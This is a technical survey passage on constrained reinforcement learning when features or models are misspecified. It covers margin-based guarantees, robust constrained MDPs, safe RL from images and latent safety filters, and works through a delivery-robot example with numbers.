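*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) presents Confident-NPG-CMDP, an algorithm that tightens the threshold. It makes the same assumption about features as Coin-Betting Politex but needs less access to the simulator, because it restarts only from states it has already visited. It therefore has to build its coreset as it runs.

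1. Add the starting state's actions to the coreset, skipping any whose features the coreset already covers. A pair x counts as covered when phi(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ phi(x) is at most 1, where G is the sum of phi(z) phi(z)ᵀ over the coreset plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.
2. Simulate the current policy from the coreset pairs. If a trajectory reaches a state with an uncovered action, stop, add that action to the coreset and collect the missing data.
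3. Once the trajectories stay inside the covered region, fit reward and utility by least squares.
4. Update the policy and the price Y by the usual primal-dual rule. If the coreset grows later, recompute the policy only in newly covered states, so that the earlier data remain valid.
5. At the end, return a policy drawn at random from all those trained.

The algorithm reuses each batch of trajectories for several updates, reweighting them to match the changing policy. As a result, the number of simulator queries grows as the inverse cube of the target error instead of the inverse fourth power.

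Feature error enters in step 3. With n pairs in the coreset, the fitted value at a covered pair can be wrong by eps_b × (1 + √n), plus sampling error. The proof then includes this error five times. Two come from comparing the actions of two policies, where the Coin-Betting Politex proof appears to omit a factor of two. Two more arise because the policy is untrained outside the covered region, and the last comes from the update to Y.

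### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The relaxed guarantee leaves the threshold alone and allows a small violation. With U as the cap on the price, the violation is at most the target error plus

5 × (1 + U) × (1 + √n) / (1 − gamma) × eps_b

In the discounted robot example, gamma is 0.9, there are 64 features, the slack is 1 and utilities range from 0 to 10. The cap is 20, and a coreset of only 64 pairs would make the feature term 9,450 × eps_b. The last step of the proof drops a division by U − Y_opt, and restoring it lowers the term to 945 × eps_b. An eps_b of 0.01 still permits a violation of 9.45, almost the whole range of utilities. The coreset may also be far larger, since the paper's upper limit on its size is about 7,200 pairs for a target error of 0.1 and coefficient vectors no longer than 10. A coreset of that size would multiply each feature error by 86 instead of 9.

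The strict guarantee allows no violation at all. The algorithm trains against b + m, where the margin m is the permitted reward loss times (1 − gamma) × zeta / 8. In the robot example, a permitted reward loss of 1 gives a margin of 0.0125. The theorem then requires

eps_b ≤ m × (1 − gamma) / (70 × (1 + U) × (1 + √n))

with U raised to 40 to allow for the smaller slack. Even with a coreset of 64 pairs, that limit is 0.00000005, or one part in 200 million of the utility scale. The condition in the body of the paper looks about 2,300 times more generous because it leaves out the constants, which appear only in the appendix.

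The relaxed guarantee holds for any eps_b but weakens as eps_b grows. The strict guarantee requires eps_b to stay below a ceiling, because the margin has to cover both sampling error and feature error, and more data can reduce only the sampling error.

Halving the slack also multiplies the query bound by 8 in the relaxed case and by 64 in the strict case. Some of the increase in the strict case is unavoidable. As Tian and colleagues recount, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved in 2022 that the samples needed for strict feasibility must grow as one over the slack squared, even in problems small enough to list every state. By contrast, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that, if small violations are acceptable, learning such a problem takes about as many episodes as learning one with no constraint.

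### The same device with exact features

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) uses a margin in a simpler way. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The method combines any solver for unconstrained problems with a separate procedure that estimates a policy's utility. If f is the larger of the solver's error and the estimation procedure's error, the theorem gives the following.

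| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Train against | b − 2f | b + 4f |
| Violation at most | 6f | 0 |
| Reward loss at most | 4f | 16f / (zeta × (1 − gamma)) |
| Condition | None | f ≤ zeta / 6 |

For the robot, the strict version requires f to be at most 0.17. But at f = 0.17, the permitted reward loss is 27, on a scale that has a maximum of 10. Keeping that loss to 1 requires an f of about 0.006.

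The paper assumes an exact linear MDP, so f contains only sampling and optimization error, and the margin shrinks towards zero with more data. If the features were wrong, f could not fall to zero, however much data was collected. The theorem would still apply, because it does not restrict the source of f. A solver that improves its policy from fitted values, as Coin-Betting Politex does, could lose up to 2 × 9 × eps_b / (1 − gamma), or 180 × eps_b, for each unit of reward per step. The condition on f would then require eps_b to be below about 0.0009.

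### The largest error a margin can absorb

The violation bound for Coin-Betting Politex has smaller constants, so it gives the repair a better chance. With 64 features and gamma = 0.9, that bound is 9 × eps_b × (22 + zeta). Training against b + m replaces the slack zeta with zeta − m, and the true constraint holds if the margin covers what remains:

m ≥ 9 × eps_b × (22 + zeta − m)

With a slack of 1, this becomes

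eps_b ≤ m / (9 × (23 − m))

A margin m of 0.5 therefore tolerates an eps_b of about 0.0025. The margin must stay below 1, because otherwise no policy strictly satisfies the tightened threshold and the bound on the loss from tightening no longer applies. As m approaches 1, the tolerable error approaches 1/198, or about 0.005, and under this bound no margin can absorb more. Restoring the missing factor of two in the proof would roughly halve both figures.

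The ceiling is proportional to the slack, except for rounding, so a slack of 0.1 lowers it to 0.0005. Slack strongly affects whether a margin can cover the violation, even though it had little effect on the violation's size.

In the tightened problem, the Lagrange multiplier is at most 1 / ((zeta − m) × (1 − gamma)), where zeta is the original slack and m is the margin. This maximum doubles when the margin takes half the slack and grows without limit as the margin approaches the full slack. Tian and colleagues bound the reward lost to tightening by this maximum times m. For large margins, a random mixture of two policies gives a better bound. Choosing the safest policy with probability m / zeta, and otherwise the best policy the original threshold permits, meets the stricter threshold, so tightening alone loses at most m / zeta of the full reward range.

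The feature error causes a second loss because the algorithm optimizes the tightened problem imperfectly. When eps_b is the largest value a given margin can absorb, the bound on this loss simplifies to 10m / (1 − m).

| Margin | Largest eps_b | Highest possible price | Loss from tightening | Loss from feature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00024 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0012 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
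| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 100 | 9 | 90 |

At a margin of 0.5, the reward guarantee rules nothing out, because no policy can lose more than 10. Keeping the total loss near 1 requires a margin of about 0.05 and features accurate to one part in 40,000 of the utility scale. These are worst-case figures, and a real robot might be safe with much less accurate features. But its safety would then depend on how it actually behaves, and the theorem would not help establish it.

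### Estimating the slack and the feature error

Choosing a margin requires knowing the slack. Tian and colleagues suggest estimating it by running a similar planner on utility alone. This estimate relies on the faulty features, as does the one in Coin-Betting Politex. Jain and colleagues declare the problem infeasible if the estimated utility is below b.

If eps_b is 0.0025, the fitted utility of a given policy is off by only about 0.02. But the planner may also miss the safest policy and choose one whose utility is up to 0.45 lower. A true slack of 1 could then be estimated as 0.53, and a margin of 0.5 would seem to use up nearly all of it. If the features are much worse than believed, the slack estimate can be too high. The margin may then exceed the true slack, leaving no policy that satisfies the tightened constraint. In that case, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier tends to rise to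 its cap, and the theorem no longer applies.

Test runs fix this part of the problem, as they do for a finished policy. Averaging the supposedly safe policy's utility over those runs gives a lower estimate of the slack without relying on the features.

The error bound is harder to obtain. Tian and colleagues assume a bound on eps_b and don't estimate it, while the generative-model paper assumes that the error is zero. Data can show that eps_b is large. For example, if no linear function fits the measured utilities at a few hundred pairs to within 0.1, then eps_b is at least about 0.1, allowing for noise. It is harder to show that eps_b is small, because the maximum includes policies and pairs that nobody has sampled. Even estimating the utility of one policy at one pair to within 0.0025, with 95% confidence and no further assumptions, takes about 30 million trajectories.

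Someone who only wants a safe robot could do without eps_b by training policies with several margins, testing each on fresh trajectories, and keeping the most productive one that passes. The evidence for safety then comes from the tests, and the margin is only a tuning parameter.

### Satisfying the constraint for a whole set of models

A different way to allow for error is to admit that the transition rule may be wrong. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, start from an uncertainty set, which is a collection of transition models that might describe the real environment. They require

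(lowest V_g(pi) over all models in the set) ≥ b

If the true model is in the set, a policy that meets this condition also meets the real constraint. In effect, each policy gets its own margin, equal to the gap between its utility in the central model and its utility in the worst model in the set. A policy that relies on precise braking gets a large margin, while one that keeps its distance gets a small one.

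The Robust Constrained Policy Optimization algorithm updates the policy in two steps. First, it searches for the model that gives the current policy the least reward and improves the policy under that model, while keeping the change small. Then it searches for the model that gives the least utility and moves to the nearest policy that appears to meet the constraint under that model. The two worst-case models can differ, and both change as the policy changes.

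The theorem bounds the worst-case violation after every update, but the bound isn't zero. It grows with the size of the update and with the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state under one model in the set and how often it visits that state under another. This ratio is sure to be finite if every state is a possible starting state, but a robot that always starts at its dock doesn't meet that condition. In large state spaces, the algorithm uses a parametric family, such as a neural network, to search for the worst model, and any shortfall in that search adds directly to the bound. Sun and colleagues assume that the shortfall is small and argue that a large enough network can make it small.

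In the experiments, the algorithm met the constraint throughout training on a gambling problem where four competitors violated it, and it was the only method to meet the constraint on a small grid called Frozen-Lake. All five methods met the constraint on a third problem. On a simulated robot that gathers objects while Gaussian noise disturbs its environment, the algorithm met the constraint and earned more reward than the non-robust methods. These tests show that the method can handle disturbances its designers anticipated, but not how to choose a set for a disturbance nobody anticipated.

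Later work changes the algorithm or the constraint but still takes the uncertainty set as given. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows very general sets, as long as the worst-case value can be computed. It does not rely on strong duality, which can fail once each policy has its own worst model. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a ball around a central model and treats the radius as a parameter. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) limit the highest cost along a trajectory instead of the total, and prove that their method exceeds the limit by at most a chosen error. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which has no constraints, draws its samples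 from the central model and also leaves the size of the set to the user.

### Who chooses the size of the set

Sun and colleagues cite an earlier paper on pest management as an example of how to construct a set of models. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggest including every model that is plausible given the recorded transitions. This provides a way to measure the required error bound when the states are known and few, but the feature-based methods have no way to measure it.

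Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 transitions from one state and action, with ten possible next states. A standard concentration inequality then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the absolute differences between the recorded frequencies and the true probabilities sum to at most 0.14. The worst model in the set allowed by this bound can move 7% of the probability to the worst next state. If that state is a jam in which the robot bumps a shelf at every step forever, and every step carries the same risk, the utility of an otherwise perfect policy falls from 10 to about 6.1. The threshold is 9, so no policy is feasible with a set this large. Raising the worst case to 9 takes about 33,000 transitions for that state and action, and similar amounts for any others the policy uses.

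The resulting set covers sampling error in the environment where the robot recorded its data. If the data come from a simulator, the set must also cover the difference between the simulator and the building, which simulator data alone cannot reveal.

### What a set over known states leaves out

Suppose again that the robot cannot observe how heavy its load is. When a person steps out, a lightly loaded robot stops in time 99% of the time and a heavily loaded one 60% of the time. The load is heavy on one shift in ten, so the pooled success rate is 95.1%. With 33,000 transitions, the set contains rates between about 93.9% and 96.3%, and the 60% rate for heavy shifts is far outside that range. More data make this worse, because the set shrinks around an average that is wrong for both kinds of shift.

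The load also persists from one encounter to the next. If the robot has just failed to stop, it is probably carrying a heavy load, so its chance of stopping at the next encounter falls to about 67%. A model over the known states gives the same probability whether or not the robot has just failed, so no model in the set can reproduce this drop.

A much larger set could include the heavy-load probabilities, but someone would have to know about the load to make the set that large, and could then add the load to the state instead. Enlarging the set also doesn't help when the error is in the utility function. In the formulation of Sun and colleagues, the transition model may vary, but the utility is a fixed function of the known state and action. If the same image and braking command produce a collision only when the load is heavy, the utility function is wrong whichever model in the set is used.

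## Constrained training from images: what the measured costs show

When a robot learns from camera images, its encoder keeps changing during training. It has no fixed feature map whose error could be bounded, so the theorems above don't cover the resulting policy. Developers therefore run the policy and compare its average total cost with the limit.

Most work on constrained training from images uses Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, where a small simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step normally adds one to the episode's cost, and the usual limit is 25 per episode. The robot starts in a safe spot, so standing still should give a cost of zero, which makes the slack equal to the limit.

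### How costs shape the features

Unsafe steps are rare, so an encoder can become good at describing images while ignoring the details that predict danger. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, make cost one of the things their world model has to predict. From each latent state, the model must reconstruct the image and predict the reward, the cost and the next latent state:

loss = image error + reward error + cost error + 0.5 × prediction error + 0.1 × regularization

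The regularization term pushes the encoder towards latent states that are easy to predict. The cost error passes back through the latent state into the encoder, so a badly predicted hazard changes the features directly. The Lagrange multiplier does not appear in this loss and affects the encoder only by changing where the robot goes, and so which images it collects.

SafeDreamer has an online version and a background version. The online version samples hundreds of 15-step plans before every action, discards those with too much predicted cost if enough others remain, and picks one with high predicted reward. The background version trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, using a Lagrange multiplier to penalize predicted cost.

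Total cost is an awkward training target because it jumps whenever a hazard enters or leaves the robot's path. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a smoother one, the feasibility score:

F = expected value of the maximum over k of gamma^k × c(k)

Here c(k) is 1 if the kth step from now is unsafe and 0 otherwise. As gamma approaches 1, F becomes the probability of at least one unsafe step. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and the robot will enter a hazard in ten steps. F is 0.90 whether the robot stays there for one step or five, but the discounted total cost is 0.90 for one step and 4.4 for five.

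Their method, Feasibility Consistent Safe RL (FCSRL), minimizes

loss = dynamics error + 2 × feasibility error

The dynamics error compares the predicted next latent state with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The policy and its value estimates take that copy's output as input, and their losses don't train the encoder. Costs therefore shape the features only through the feasibility error. But the constraint limits the number of unsafe steps, and the feasibility error doesn't train the encoder to distinguish briefly entering a hazard from staying in one for a long time.

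Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, leave the encoder alone and train a separate network to predict how many steps remain before the next unsafe one. After each episode, they label every state with that number, up to a horizon of 80 steps in the Safety Gym tasks, and minimize

loss = −log(probability the network gave to the observed number)

The network outputs a probability for each group of four steps. The policy receives these probabilities alongside the encoder's features, so it can still use warning signs that the encoder discarded. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon is a weakness. The start of a long one-way track looks safe even if the track ends in a hazard.

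### The costs they measured

All three groups averaged five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Tasks | Limit | Final cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Five, from images | 2 | Near zero | Curves only |
| FCSRL | Six, from sensor readings | 10 | 9.3 to 10.4 | Curves only |
| Steps-to-cost features | One, from colour images | 10 | Not given | 17 per 1,000 steps |

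After 2 million steps, SafeDreamer's background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. LAMBDA is an earlier image-based method from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), which left open how to satisfy constraints during learning as well as at the end. On a simulated racetrack, SafeDreamer earned about a fifth less reward than the same kind of world model without a constraint, but its average cost was 0.43, compared with 56 for the unconstrained model.

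Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 instead of 0 because the cost model makes small errors. It may predict a cost slightly above zero even in a perfectly safe state, and a planner with a limit of zero would then reject every plan.

FCSRL's final costs in the table come from tasks without images. On three image tasks, FCSRL met the cost limit and got higher reward than the other feature-learning methods Cen and colleagues tested, but they published those results only as curves.

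Mani and colleagues added their features to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard method. With colour images, the average return rose from 2.5 to 8.1, and the average training cost fell from 20 to 17 per 1,000 steps, a fall of 15%, although the paper's table prints 30%. With a simulated laser scanner instead of a camera, the average training cost fell from 16.1 to 14.9. All four average costs are above the limit of 10.

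The higher return from images is fairly convincing for five runs, but the lower cost is not. If the quoted spreads are standard deviations between runs, the difference of 3 in cost has a standard error of about 2.2.

### Poor features can cost reward instead of safety

Cen and colleagues removed parts of FCSRL one at a time on PointGoal2, a crowded navigation task, using sensor readings and a limit of 10.

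| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 | 10.0 ± 7.8 |
| Without the dynamics error | 10.3 | 9.4 ± 8.5 |
| Without the feasibility error | 7.1 | 9.8 ± 9.4 |
| Policy sees only the latent state, not the raw readings | 5.9 | 9.7 ± 0.8 |

Removing the feasibility error cut reward by 44% and left the average cost almost unchanged. The likely reason is that training raises the Lagrange multiplier whenever the measured cost is over the limit. If the features represent the hazards imprecisely, the multiplier keeps rising until the robot stays well away from anything that might be a hazard, which lowers its reward. Coin-Betting Politex cannot correct for feature error this way, because it checks the constraint with the same fitted values that may be wrong.

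Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark. When they varied the training settings for three constrained methods, cost stayed close to the limit under most settings, while reward changed a lot. Average cost is therefore a weak test of the features, and reward at a given cost is a better one.

In SafeDreamer, the features did affect safety. When Huang and colleagues removed the image error from the loss, cost did not fall, apparently because the cost labels alone were too sparse to train the encoder to represent hazards. A larger latent state brought larger reductions in cost. The background version also adjusts its multiplier using predicted costs, so a world model that fails to predict hazards can keep the multiplier too low. Real costs correct the world model only later, when they are used as new training labels.

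The form of the safety signal also matters. Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution over steps with a single estimate of the current policy's chance of reaching an unsafe state. The benefit disappeared, probably because CPO already estimates the current policy's expected cost.

Even perfect features would not have been enough for every planner. Huang and colleagues gave one planner the simulator itself, with the true state and dynamics. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, because it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the cost beyond that.

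Cen and colleagues also came unusually close to measuring misspecification. They fitted a linear function to predict estimated future costs on PointGoal2 from FCSRL's latent state, which has 64 numbers in the sensor-reading tasks. The mean squared error was 17.6, so a typical error was about 4.2 units on a scale of 0 to 100. An encoder trained to predict total cost had a similar mean squared error, 17.3.

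The largest error must be at least as big as the typical one. With an eps_b of 4.2, the bound of Jain and colleagues would allow a violation of more than 7,000 on that scale of 100, but the trained policies averaged close to their limit. The comparison is rough, since the policy also read the raw sensor values and part of the error is noise in the estimated costs. Still, it suggests that the worst-case bound poorly predicts these systems' average behavior.

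### ActSafe: a proof about states and a heuristic for images

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, have both a safety theorem and a version that works from images. The theorem says that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every training episode. It assumes that:

- the agent observes the true state;
- it knows the cost function;
- the next state is a smooth, unknown function of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise;
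- that function belongs to a class defined by a known kernel and has bounded complexity;
- the agent starts with at least one safe policy.

The kernel assumption has the same role here as realizability. If it holds, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, can produce error bars that contain the truth with high probability. ActSafe runs only policies that it can show to be safe under the worst model within those bars. Among these, it prefers policies that lead to situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the error bars shrink, ActSafe can show that more policies are safe.

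On two small control problems with observed states, the Gaussian-process version incurred no cost while exploring, but a variant that relied on the average prediction did.

Very little of the proof applies when the agent learns from images. The agent no longer sees the state, and a small ensemble of learned world models replaces the full set of plausible ones. Planning against the worst member of the ensemble is still pessimistic, but nothing guarantees that the real environment is no worse than that member. A warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the agent is not penalized for unsafe behaviour, replaces the known safe policy. As and colleagues say that they apply the ideas "heuristically" here.

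The heuristic helps. Over ten seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint much less during training than LAMBDA, CPO and the background version of SafeDreamer, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. But its caution depends on disagreement among the ensemble's members, which all learn from the same images. If the delivery robot's camera cannot show that its load is heavy, they may all predict the same wrong stopping distance.

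### Rankings and more recent results

Huang and colleagues found SafeDreamer far safer than LAMBDA, but in tests by As and colleagues, SafeDreamer's background version generally did worse than LAMBDA on both cost and reward. Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit to 2 and gave the robot a rear camera as well as a front one, while As and colleagues followed LAMBDA's original set-up. A hazard behind a robot with only a front camera is hidden state, so the extra camera may account for part of the difference.

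Newer methods also build on constrained world models. *PIGDreamer* (2025) guides the world model with privileged information, which is available in training but not at test time. Training took 22% longer than for SafeDreamer. A distillation variant in the same paper had average costs between 3.1 and 12.4 on five tasks, so privileged information does not automatically bring cost close to zero. *SafeDojo* (2026) extended the approach to robot models that take both images and language, using a video world model to predict collision risk from latent states.

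The CRAX results are the most careful recent comparison of images with sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues trained one unconstrained and three constrained methods for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, 128 test episodes and a cost limit of 25. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including the unconstrained one, learned a useful policy from images. On the other three, using images reduced the reward and made the limit harder to meet, especially when the camera viewed the robot from outside. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier therefore does not always make up for poor features. The comparison did not include world models, which may do better.

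### What an average below the limit can rule out

FCSRL's average cost on PointGoal2 is 10.0, with a spread of 7.8. If that is the spread between the five runs, some runs must have been well over the limit of 10, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.3 to 19.7.

More seeds narrow such intervals, but slowly. In CRAX, the typical 95% interval extended 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% with twenty, because training occasionally failed altogether. A few seeds can also understate the uncertainty. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

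Extra seeds help measure how reliable the training method is, but deploying a particular policy requires more test episodes of that policy, especially to catch rare failures. Huang and colleagues tested with ten episodes. If none had a serious crash, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above 26% per episode. The same result over the 128 episodes used in CRAX would rule out rates above 2.3%. A low average cost doesn't rule out serious crashes either, because a crash that ends in one unsafe step adds only one to the total cost, however much damage it does.

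These calculations also assume that the test episodes resemble the ones the robot will meet later. If the test building has no glass doors, a low average cost doesn't show how safely the robot behaves around them. *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes this problem in policies trained only on recorded data, which can meet unfamiliar combinations of reward-related and cost-related features at test time, and its method learns separate representations for the two kinds of features. SafeDreamer's driving test avoided most of the problem by using the same road for training and testing, with the other vehicles in new positions each time. The car reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2, but those drives don't show what its cost would be on a different road.

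## Safety certificates computed in a learned latent space

When a limit on the average cost is not enough, developers often enforce state-wise safety with a safety filter, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that looks unsafe. Any policy can propose the actions, including one trained by the methods above, because the guarantee depends only on the filter.

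Many filters rely on a barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative on a set of safe states. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −alpha × h

Here alpha is a positive constant, the decay rate. Suppose the delivery robot must stay behind a line on the floor, one metre ahead, because people walk on the other side. If x1 is the robot's position in metres, then h = 1 − x1 is the distance left. With alpha at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres from the line, and not at all at the line. If the policy outputs 0.6 metres per second when the limit is 0.4, the filter reduces the speed to 0.4, the nearest permitted value. At worst h shrinks exponentially, so it never drops below zero, and a robot that starts behind the line stays there.

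That argument assumes the filter has the exact position. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) turns a known bound on the state-estimation error into a margin. If the position estimate may be off by 0.1 metres, the filter acts as if the line were 0.1 metres closer. The proof requires every measurement, such as a camera image, to determine the true state uniquely.

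A filter that works on a latent state z computes a barrier B(z) from the encoder's output, with no such estimate to correct, and uses a learned model to predict how z will change. The prediction may be wrong, and two true states with different levels of safety may share the same z, so the filter needs a separate margin for each problem.

### The margin for latent-model error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out the margin for wrong predictions. Let e be the latent-model error, which is the largest gap, over all states in the region where the robot operates, between how fast the latent state really changes and how fast the model predicts it will change. Let L be the barrier's steepness, the most that B can change per unit of change in z. The true rate of change of B then differs from the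 predicted rate by at most L × e. If the filter enforces the barrier condition on the learned model, the real system satisfies

rate of change of B ≥ −alpha × B − L × e

The right-hand side is zero when B = −L × e / alpha and positive when B is lower, so B cannot fall below −L × e / alpha if it starts above that value.

Suppose the robot's wheels can slip, so that it moves towards the line up to 0.05 metres per second faster than the model predicts. The barrier 1 − x1 has a steepness of 1, so with alpha = 0.5 the margin is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 metres. At the line, the filter sets the robot's commanded speed to zero, but slip can still carry it forward at 0.05 metres per second. At 0.1 metres past the line, the barrier condition requires the robot to reverse at 0.05 metres per second, which is enough to cancel the slip. To keep the robot behind the real line, the designer sets the filter's line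 0.1 metres earlier.

A larger alpha reduces the margin. At alpha = 2 the margin is only 0.025 metres, but the filter then lets the robot approach at 1.6 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, which is safe only if the robot can brake hard enough.

The theorem's second condition is that the barrier must exclude every latent state that any unsafe true state maps to, with the margin included. If one unsafe state shares its latent state with a thousand safe ones, the filter must avoid the safe ones too.

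Lutkus and colleagues tested the margin in a simulation of two cars. The full state consists of each car's position and heading, six numbers in total. One car drives straight at a speed of 1, and the filter controls the other. The researchers chose the encoder by hand. It keeps the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading, and the latent model receives the other car's heading as a fixed parameter.

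An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit of speed acts on the controlled car, so e = 1. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a threshold, so L = 1, and alpha is 2. This gives a margin of 0.5, so the filter must enforce a distance of 5 to keep the cars at least 4.5 apart. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars together, and the unfiltered controller would have broken the limit. With the filter, the controlled car reached its goal and stayed at least 4.5 from the other car.

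The margin works here because the experimenters set the size of the disturbance and so knew e exactly. The encoder also keeps all the information that affects safety, since the distance between the cars depends only on their relative position. With an encoder trained on images, e may be unknown, and the encoder may discard information that affects safety.

Their other study used a learned encoder that compresses the four numbers describing a cartpole into two. It concerns stability, so it uses a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target and should shrink at every step. On the latent model, each step reduces V to at most 0.85 of its previous value. The model's error, e, can add as much as L × e to V at each step, where L is the steepness of V, so V is only guaranteed to settle below L × e / (1 − 0.85). With an estimated steepness of 25.6 and an estimated error of 0.0183, this bound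 is about 3.1. The theorem covers starting values of V only up to 6.71, so even from the highest of these it guarantees little more than a halving of V.

Calculating the error's effect on V directly, instead of multiplying L by e, lowered the bound to 1.93. The simulated cartpoles did better than either bound and converged to the target. Lutkus and colleagues estimated the region and the constants numerically, which they state is not a rigorous verification.

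*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) uses a similar margin to transfer a barrier from a simple hand-written model to a simulated quadrotor. It leaves for future work the problem of learning the link between the two systems from data.

### Steep barriers and rare large errors

In practice, both L and e can be large. Barriers tend to be steep because people label images as "safe" or "failed", which is easier than judging how close each one is to failure. A classifier trained on such labels is almost flat within each class and jumps at the boundary. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on the steepness of a safety value computed from such a classifier. The bound is proportional to the classifier's steepness.

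Adding a penalty on the classifier's gradient, using the same labels, made its output smoother. On a simulated car that steers around two obstacles using images, the largest change in the output within one step fell by 86%, from 1.2 to 0.17, and accuracy stayed about the same. The smoother output also made gentler corrections possible. A filter that chose the nearest acceptable action changed the steering by 45% less than one that handed control to a backup policy. Both filters kept the car safe in all 100 runs, while the unfiltered policy did so in 41.

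Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Both filters prevented every spill, but the arm completed 80% of the lifts with the gentle filter and 38% with the one that switched to a backup. These results show that smoother barriers are more useful, but not that the filters are safe in every state. Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned representation, dynamics and value estimates rule out a formal guarantee.

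The worst-case error e can also be too large for the theorem to certify a barrier. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues to a simulated quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate 1.2 metres wide. A learned encoder compresses 16 numbers into eight, and three barriers cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The largest model error over 547 recorded steps near the gate was 2.46. To cover it, each barrier would have needed an allowance 7 to 10 times as large as the one in the filter, so the theorem certifies none of them.

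The filter's allowance covered the error in 99.5% of recorded steps. At 50 decisions a second, the error would exceed the allowance about once every four seconds. The largest errors came mainly from extreme swings near the edge of the training data, where a pilot would most want a guarantee.

Wu and colleagues still improved the filter in practice. Instead of encoding only the estimated state, they encoded a set of states that allows for measurement error and required every resulting latent state to be safe. This filter got the quadrotor through the gate from all five starting conditions. Checking only the estimated state succeeded once, and adding the same fixed margin to every barrier succeeded twice. On average, the vertical barrier needed 12 times as much allowance as the swing barrier, so the fixed margin was too small for the vertical barrier and larger than necessary for the swing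 barrier.

Five flights per method is a small test. The set also covers only errors in measuring the state. Better sensors would shrink the set but would not restore information that the encoder discards.

### True states that share a latent state

Now suppose the delivery robot carries a tall load that can lean forward. Let x2 be how far the front of the load sticks out ahead of the robot, in metres. The true safety is the gap between the load and the line:

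h = 1 − x1 − x2

The encoder outputs only the robot's position, so z = x1 and the filter uses B = 1 − x1. The encoder maps all true states with the same position to the same latent state, whatever their lean. Such a set of true states is called a fiber. B is constant on each fiber, while h varies with the lean.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this variation. They pick a reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect, D, as the largest drop in h from that state to any other state on the fiber that the system can reach. If the reference is an upright load and the lean never exceeds 0.3 metres, then D = 0.3.

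Their main theorem combines this with the margin for model error.

1. By the argument of Lutkus and colleagues, B stays at or above −L × e / alpha.
2. The designer must make sure that B is no higher than h at the reference state.
3. At any other reachable state on the fiber, h is at most D lower than at the reference state.

Taking D as its largest value over all fibers, the true safety therefore satisfies

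h ≥ −(L × e / alpha + D)

With L = 1, e = 0.05 and alpha = 0.5, the robot needs a margin of 0.1 metres for model error and 0.3 metres for the lean. The floor of −0.4 means the load could stick out 0.4 metres beyond the line. To prevent this, the designer sets the filter's line at 0.6 metres instead of 1. Slipping wheels can then carry the robot to 0.7 metres, and the load can lean another 0.3 metres, which brings it exactly to the real line.

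In this example the robot can always stop, so moving the line only restricts where it can go. In general, the designer must check that some available action still satisfies the barrier condition at the new boundary. If the robot had only 0.3 metres to work in, a margin of 0.4 metres would leave it no permitted position.

The defect is finite here only because something limits the lean. Mootz and colleagues study a system with two coordinates, which can be written for the robot as

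rate of change of x1 = u

rate of change of x2 = k × x1 − a × x2

The action u is the robot's speed. The term k × x1 is a push that depends on the robot's position, such as the effect of a sloping floor, and a is how strongly the load springs back. If k = 0.3, a = 1 and x1 stays between −1 and 1, a lean that starts within 0.3 metres stays in that range. More generally, the defect is finite whenever the hidden part of the state contracts at a steady rate, the push on it is bounded, and h changes at a bounded rate along a fiber.

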